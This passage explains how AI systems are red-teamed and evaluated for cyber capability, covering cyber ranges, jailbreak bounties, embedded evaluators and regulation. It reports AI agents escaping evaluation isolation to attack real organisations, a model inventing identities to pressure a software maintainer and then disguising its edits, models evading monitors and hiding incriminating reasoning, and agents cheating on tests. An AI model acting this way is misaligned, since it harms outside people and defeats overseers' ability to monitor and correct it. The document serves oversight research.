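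Testers rank a finding by how much harm an attacker could do with it and how easy it is to exploit. Suppose a tester hides an instruction in a referral letter and a hospital's AI assistant follows it. The tester then checks what the assistant can access. The finding is minor if the assistant can only display text to one doctor, but if it can open every patient's record and send email, an attacker could use the same method to leak the whole database.

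Many testers rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Jailbreaks have no equally established scale, but in September 2026 OpenAI was working with other companies on a common rating.

The developer then repairs the fault, and the testers try again. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually exact dates for this sequence. SecureBio tests models for biological risks rather than cybersecurity, but the procedure is the same. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model: some with full safeguards, one without the separate filters that screen for biological misuse, and one without any biological safeguards.

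| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | It delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated candidates for release |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio found that the version without the separate filters rarely refused requests to evade screening, though earlier models in the same configuration had refused them. OpenAI then supplied a new version, which refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would have been protected, but by one layer of defence instead of two. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, and had the updated candidates for only seven of those days.

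In these voluntary engagements, the developer decides whether to release the model, and the public may not learn the test results until after the release. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after customers could start using the model.

### Bounties and disclosure after release

Attackers keep looking for weaknesses after a testing engagement ends, so developers also need a way to receive reports from outsiders. A bug bounty pays people who report weaknesses under published rules, which usually permit researchers to attack certain systems. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the weakness privately and gives the owner time to fix it before publishing it (90 days is a common deadline).

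Companies have differed on whether jailbreaks qualify for a reward. OpenAI excluded them when it opened its bug bounty in April 2023. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets past a model's safeguards on many topics.

Disclosure works less well for AI safeguards than for code. A programmer can correct a faulty line and check the correction, but a jailbreak exploits behaviour the model has learned, so retraining may block one wording and leave others open. The same jailbreak may work on other companies' models, and those companies need time to respond before anyone publishes it. OpenAI retests each new model against the jailbreaks it already knows about and has a round-the-clock team for new ones. Neither these efforts nor a bounty measures how secure a system is, because a lack of reports may only mean the reward is too small.

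Capability tests can also lead to disclosures of flaws in other people's software. GPT-6 Astra used two zero-days during one of OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Someone else with an equally capable model might find such a flaw before the maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the update, which is one reason to restrict a new model's cyber capabilities at first.

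### How a cyber range works

The simplest capability test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Anthropic's model solved 73% of expert-level challenges, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a single skill, while a real attack can require dozens of steps across many computers.

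A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a whole sequence of attack steps. AISI has experts build a simulated network whose computers, services and vulnerabilities form that sequence. The model starts with a goal and access to the network, and works without human help until it succeeds or uses up its budget.

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from looking around a company network to taking it over. It contains about 20 computers in four subnetworks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

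The average number of steps completed reflects partial progress, so it can distinguish between models that never finish. But a model that gets stuck gets no credit for later steps it might have managed. This happened to Mythos Preview in "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI could not conclude from its failure that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

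The number of runs solved is closer to what a victim would care about, but ten runs give only a rough estimate. Solving 3 of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, but that improvement could be luck. The same version also solved "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of progress.

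Both scores depend on the token budget, which limits how much text the model may process and produce in a run. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones". Its graphs, which The Decoder describes, plot completed steps against tokens used. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score. An attacker with more money than the tester can therefore get further with the same model.

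Testers also have to read the records of successful runs, because a model that reaches the goal through a fault in the test has not shown that it can carry out the intended attack. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Zero Energy

"The Last Ones" is a weakly defended network with a planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The reviewers found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

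The model had to recover a reusable credential for an administrator account in the research part of the network, starting without login details or hints. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the time and cost.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
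|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines used that figure, but the median run took three times as long.

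Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to solve the range. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy has no planted route, so it has no preset list of steps to count. Each run is scored only as a success or failure, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score does not show how close it came. Scores also depend on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. Time limits can have the same effect. AISI had the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and a single median run of the slower GPT-6 Astra would have taken almost half of those four days.

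Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a member of the public would face.
- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them.
- One of Windows' defences for stored credentials was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
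- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.
- A configuration mistake gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' skill, because better tools, a larger budget or a human partner might improve their performance. But the result can't safely be treated as a minimum for breaking into a company from outside, because the configuration mistake removed part of that task. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

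The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Haigh advised organisations to fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours, not days, and to take offline any old systems they can't update or monitor. He expects models with public parameters, whose safeguards users can remove, to reach this level of capability during 2027.

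### How OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was on sale three months before AISI published its Zero Energy result, so OpenAI had to base its decision on earlier evidence. In August 2026, the company said the model might reach the Critical level and paused internal work that didn't meet its new security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, its first at that level.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It combined them into attacks that gained control outside the browser's sandbox and gave an ordinary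 user full control of the operating system.

Outside testers confirmed the improvement but not every part of the rating. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system that let an attacker run commands on the server. Irregular is reporting the zero-days to the companies concerned.

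But neither model solved a challenge in the hardest category, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though OpenAI's experts did. They may have used "hardened" differently, or OpenAI's experts may have chosen better targets for the model. Irregular does not state how many days it had, so it's hard to tell whether Astra lacked the ability to solve the hardest challenges or only the time.

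Irregular's difficulty categories also need some caution because they are predictions. Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges but only 30% of the "medium" ones. Scores for evading detection were nearly the same for both models, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. This supports the NCSC's warning against assuming that a model that can break into a network can also avoid a security team.

OpenAI's framework allows it to release a model rated Critical if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating, but restricted who could use the model's cyber skills. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work, and vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak. The broadly released version helps with tasks such as reviewing code for weaknesses but refuses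 to write working demonstrations of an attack, according to *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* in The Indian Express.

OpenAI also changed the safeguards. It trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, and the refusal rate on its cyber jailbreak tests rose from 59% for Sol to 91.5% for Astra. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky. A separate monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, including a legitimate one that it misclassifies. Astra still complied with 8.5% of the test jailbreaks, so the outer filters and account checks remain necessary.

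OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to, and that it was less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. The monitor OpenAI had added depends partly on the model's written reasoning, which had become a less reliable guide by the time the monitor was introduced.

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, based partly on a simulation with 54,218 internal tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in Astra's runs, compared with 73 in Sol's. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard security tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

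AISI found the opposite pattern in a different simulation. It tested a pre-release version of Astra without its cyber classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse. Without being instructed to, Astra attacked simulated maintainers of open-source software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Next Web (September 2026) reports that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. OpenAI had based its cheating test on an attack its own agents had carried out in July, so Astra's perfect score may show only that it had learned to avoid that kind of attack. AISI tested another kind and published the result on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

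Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that officials in the White House's voluntary review had requested no changes to the safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*.

### Tests that reached real systems

The July attack began in a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, in which OpenAI's agents had to exploit software flaws. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

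Isolation had failed in two places, allowing the agents to communicate with each other and reach an outside company. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, strengthened its network controls and expanded monitoring. It also said the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the test was more dangerous than the product, because the agents had the same skills with fewer safeguards.

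OpenAI's internal testing also needed better isolation. An experimental version of Astra gained administrator control over parts of the company's infrastructure during testing, and staff did not notice immediately.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April, according to a July report by Anadolu Agency. Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Tests that Irregular ran for Meta and Google also reached real systems.

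In the best-documented case, AISI's own, agents from seven models made 122 attempts at two cyber ranges from 25 to 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people or organisations in 10 of those attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, then invented several people and used these false identities to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One agent also left public instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents used them.

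AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had escaped from the test environment. It wanted to measure what a model could do with the resources of a human attacker, and it had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models. AISI says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people, and in some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within its limits. The faulty instruction can't be the full explanation, since other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

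AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the activity had begun three days earlier. A monitor designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and made three changes. It tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during runs, and reviewed how it designs tests. Testers must now justify internet access in each case, and they check that a task can be solved by the intended route. By 1 October, AISI was able to resume most of its evaluations. It later ran Zero Energy without internet access, and cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that separate monitoring kept the models within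 the test.

### Is testing worth the danger?

These incidents support the view that the tests are a hazard. Testers take the most capable models, remove their safeguards, set them a very hard goal and run them many times. The programmer Simon Willison introduced AISI's report with "It happened again" (Willison, 2026). AISI admits that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

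AISI replies that it exists to find such behaviour before more capable systems reach the public. The July incident is a weak example of this because it put outsiders at risk who had not agreed to take part, and harming them in a test is not much better than harming them with a released product.

But testing doesn't have to happen on the open internet. AISI used simulated software maintainers in September to measure unauthorised attacks on them, and it found the Astra models' most impressive attack skills on an offline network. These tests put no outsiders at risk and still revealed much of what made the July runs alarming.

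Simulation makes tests less realistic. An offline model can't look up information or download tools as a human attacker would, so the test may underestimate what it can do. A model might also behave differently if it recognises a simulation. AISI couldn't tell how far the agents in July believed they were in a fictional scenario, and the same doubt applies when a model behaves well in a simulation. These are reasons to interpret the results cautiously, and perhaps to allow a few closely supervised internet connections, but not to give every run open access.

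Releasing a model without such tests would be worse. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber skills because tests had shown how strong they were. Without that evidence, the company would have had less reason to restrict them, and far more people could have used them than ever take part in a test. A released model's mistakes are also harder to contain because so many people can use it. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour, but no developer could count on doing that once customers had built the model into their own products.

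Pausing the tests while releases continue is a poor compromise. It protects third parties from the tests, but leaves developers and the public with less evidence about the models released in the meantime. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

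## What outside testers may see, and how independent they are

AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release because OpenAI chose to provide the model. No British law entitles the institute to see an AI model. How much an outside test can show depends on who chooses the tester, what the tester may see, who may publish the results, and whether a bad result can stop the release.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Access | Who may publish | Can a finding stop release? |
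|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, from qualified independent evaluators | Whatever the evaluation needs | The developer reports to the Commission's AI Office; the public may get only a summary | Not by itself, but the Commission can restrict the model |
| US executive order 14409 | The government | The model, for up to 30 days | Officials, who may share assessments with developers and researchers | No |
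| UK AI Security Institute | The developer decides whether to supply a model | By agreement | The institute | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR, with narrow redactions | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed questions, models and periods | Apollo, but OpenAI can redact evidence | No |

### The EU's rule and its exceptions

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers of the most capable models a way to show they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to testing it themselves.

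A provider can do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, which roughly means that the new model is no more capable in the relevant respect and at least as well protected. Flagship models will seldom qualify, because they are usually released for their greater capability. The second is when the provider searched early for an evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

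The second exception could apply widely, because few organisations can do this work and "qualified" is open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop its AI Office held on the question. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the office also seeks experts on evaluations carried out inside companies.

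The provider still decides whether to release the model after a bad test result. But the AI Act gives the Commission a power that no other body in the table has. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, demand access to the source code, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model, with fines for refusal.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, instead requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, how far outside evaluators were involved. The act does not itself require an audit, so its main effect is to show when a developer has not used outside testers.

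### The American order

President Trump signed executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its testing scheme covers only cyber capabilities. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking how well a model can attack computer systems. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies.

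Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to select. These partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water. The release to partners may come well before the public release.

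Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. If the NSA found a model alarming, the order would give it no power to block or delay the model's release.

The White House says it chose a voluntary scheme because heavy regulation would stifle innovation, while cooperation with industry gets the best technology into use quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three drawbacks of this choice: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so officials are evidently willing to stop a model, though not under this order.

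*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. Officials requested no changes to GPT-6 Astra's safety measures, but nobody outside can check what that means because the benchmark and threshold are secret.

Mingyan Liu makes a related criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order's wording is less clear, because three agencies develop the benchmark together and "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, to individual models or to both. Liu also objects that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although they get early access to the most powerful models.

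To fix this, she proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The standards agency NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners.

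The proposal would make errors easier to catch, and the criteria would let a rejected hospital or bank see why it did not qualify. It would do less to make testing independent of the government, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The public would still not see the results.

Attempts to get more information have failed so far. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

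### A testing centre without a head

The administration recently renamed the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026), in early November it had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The head of its parent institute was filling in after one director had lasted days and the next a few months.

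The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear officials will soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen. A larger centre that doesn't publish would help the government, but nobody else could use its findings to check on the companies.

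### The UK institute's place in the queue

AISI depends on voluntary agreements with mostly American developers. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) cited a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Neither company had answered Kelly's request for confirmation.

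But AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra by 10 November, a week before its release. The two reports are compatible if the White House wanted early access but not exclusive access, which is how the officials described the request. The September report does not suggest that AISI had lost access permanently.

But Britain's AISI still loses testing time when American reviewers go first and the release date stays fixed. If the account is right, it could not test the September models before their public release.

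### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI had previously used outsiders to test models for dangerous capabilities, review its methods, and try models on real expert tasks. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to internal models, records and staff, and can study a model during training and internal use. A test of the finished product would come too late to catch problems at those stages, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

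Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is an association of evaluation organisations. Its five conditions are:

- evaluators have full editorial control, no owner or other significant business among the developers, and no payment that depends on their findings;
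- companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements;
- evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, can speak to the company's board without a filter, and accept redactions only on narrow grounds and through a time-limited process;
- companies don't retaliate, and the evaluators' funding is secure even if their findings are unflattering;
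- evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, except to the data of customers and other third parties.

At the end of September, the leading American developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

**Anthropic.** On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company laptops and access to internal systems, broadly comparable to what its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without approval. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can redact only narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR can object publicly, without revealing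 the content, if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much. The team also can't share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

This comes close to the forum's conditions, except that Anthropic generally withholds model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, though it can make exceptions. The forum allows companies to redact intellectual property from publications, but not to keep it from evaluators.

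METR is also the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Most of the details in the table come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

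| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed questions, models and periods, and staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | One training run, with a narrower scope than METR had proposed in October |
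| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough and, in 2027, how they affect release decisions | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves beforehand |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI for four months and write two reports. They can examine training code and data, query intermediate versions of models, and read a model's reasoning alongside the rewards it received. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports.

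Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation, such as that a model tried to switch off a monitor, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm something and Apollo has no independent evidence, Apollo can still disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, without revealing the information itself, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

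### Is it "employee-like"?

Critics argue that this is far less than Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the research teams.

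OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. It also has a process for giving statements about things assessors learn informally.

The critics are right about the promise, and Apollo's terms are the best evidence. They require Apollo to tell management before having a substantive conversation with anyone at OpenAI who isn't on a list, which an employee doesn't need to do. OpenAI's reply about standards is also weak, because the forum had published its conditions two months earlier and Anthropic had already given METR broader access. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, which requires less than Altman's pledge, as IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

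The assessments still have some value because few outsiders have ever seen the rewards and reasoning from a leading developer's training runs, and Apollo needs these to find out whether training encourages a model to deceive. The terms are also better than in OpenAI's first attempt, a pilot from 21 July to 11 August in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI staff escorted them on site. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

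Goodfire's role is the least like an independent assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, because Goodfire's specialists will help OpenAI debug and improve its models. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make the models safer, but a company that helps fix a model is badly placed to judge whether the fix worked.

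### Who pays, and who gets invited back

The usual worry about independence is that evaluators won't criticise a company that pays them. Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator raises this worry. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The fee would satisfy the forum's conditions as long as it doesn't depend on the findings, but the joint business does not satisfy them, because Accenture could lose far more than the fee by publishing a damaging report.

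METR avoids this problem by relying on donations and accepting no payment for its evaluations. It does receive access to models and free use of them, which it needs for its research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An evaluator that loses this access cannot do its work, even if its funding is secure.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that conflict-of-interest rules can't remove this pressure. He criticises AEF-1, the forum's more detailed standard, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The forum could close those gaps by rewriting the standard, but testers would still hope to be invited back, since the developer decides whom to invite.

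There is more evidence that testers face this pressure than that it affects their findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot with several companies, discloses that METR tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions, but buyers and regulators would have found such comparisons useful. However, METR also reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace and which planned to go public that month.

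Who chooses the evaluator therefore matters more than who pays. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. A public body could assign evaluators to developers for fixed terms and fund them through an industry levy, so that no single company could punish an evaluator for an unfavourable report.

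### Secrecy, delay and scarce expertise

Companies have legitimate secrets, some of which would be dangerous if misused. But secrecy can also keep important evidence from readers, as it did with METR's November report. METR had about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

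Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to speed up too, which would increase the danger. This project was separate from the embedded team, so the newer terms did not apply to it.

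His second reason is a good one for keeping the details from the public, but not for leaving METR's reading of them unchecked. A second evaluator, or a government body with secure facilities, could examine the full evidence and report whether it supports the conclusions. METR also made a company's influence easier to trace in May, when it published both the original and updated versions of a review of Anthropic's risk report, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026).

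Delay is also a drawback. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. A 30-day government review that began only after the model was finished would take up 40% of that interval. This is a reason to start the review earlier rather than skip it. Embedded evaluators can work during training.

The strongest practical argument for letting companies lead is that they know their systems best and outside experts are scarce. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. A small team with employee-level access will leave many of the documents it receives unread. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had this problem during their six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they gave much of the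 analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

More staff would help with the reading, but the testing methods are also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results show much beyond the settings tested. Even a fully independent evaluator with full access would have this problem.

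Scarcity also means that the same few organisations test for several developers. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can apply what it learns about methods at one to the other. But if its methods miss a type of misbehaviour, they may miss it at both companies, and two reassuring reports would then provide little more evidence than one.

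## Monitoring a system in use

Even a fully independent test before release covers only one version of a system and a limited set of inputs. Post-deployment monitoring is any continuous or occasional measurement of a system, and of the parts it interacts with, after people have started using it.

### Why earlier results stop applying

Real inputs may differ from those a developer tested. Epic, an American maker of hospital record software, built a sepsis model on data from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well it separates patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.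 At the alert threshold they examined, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

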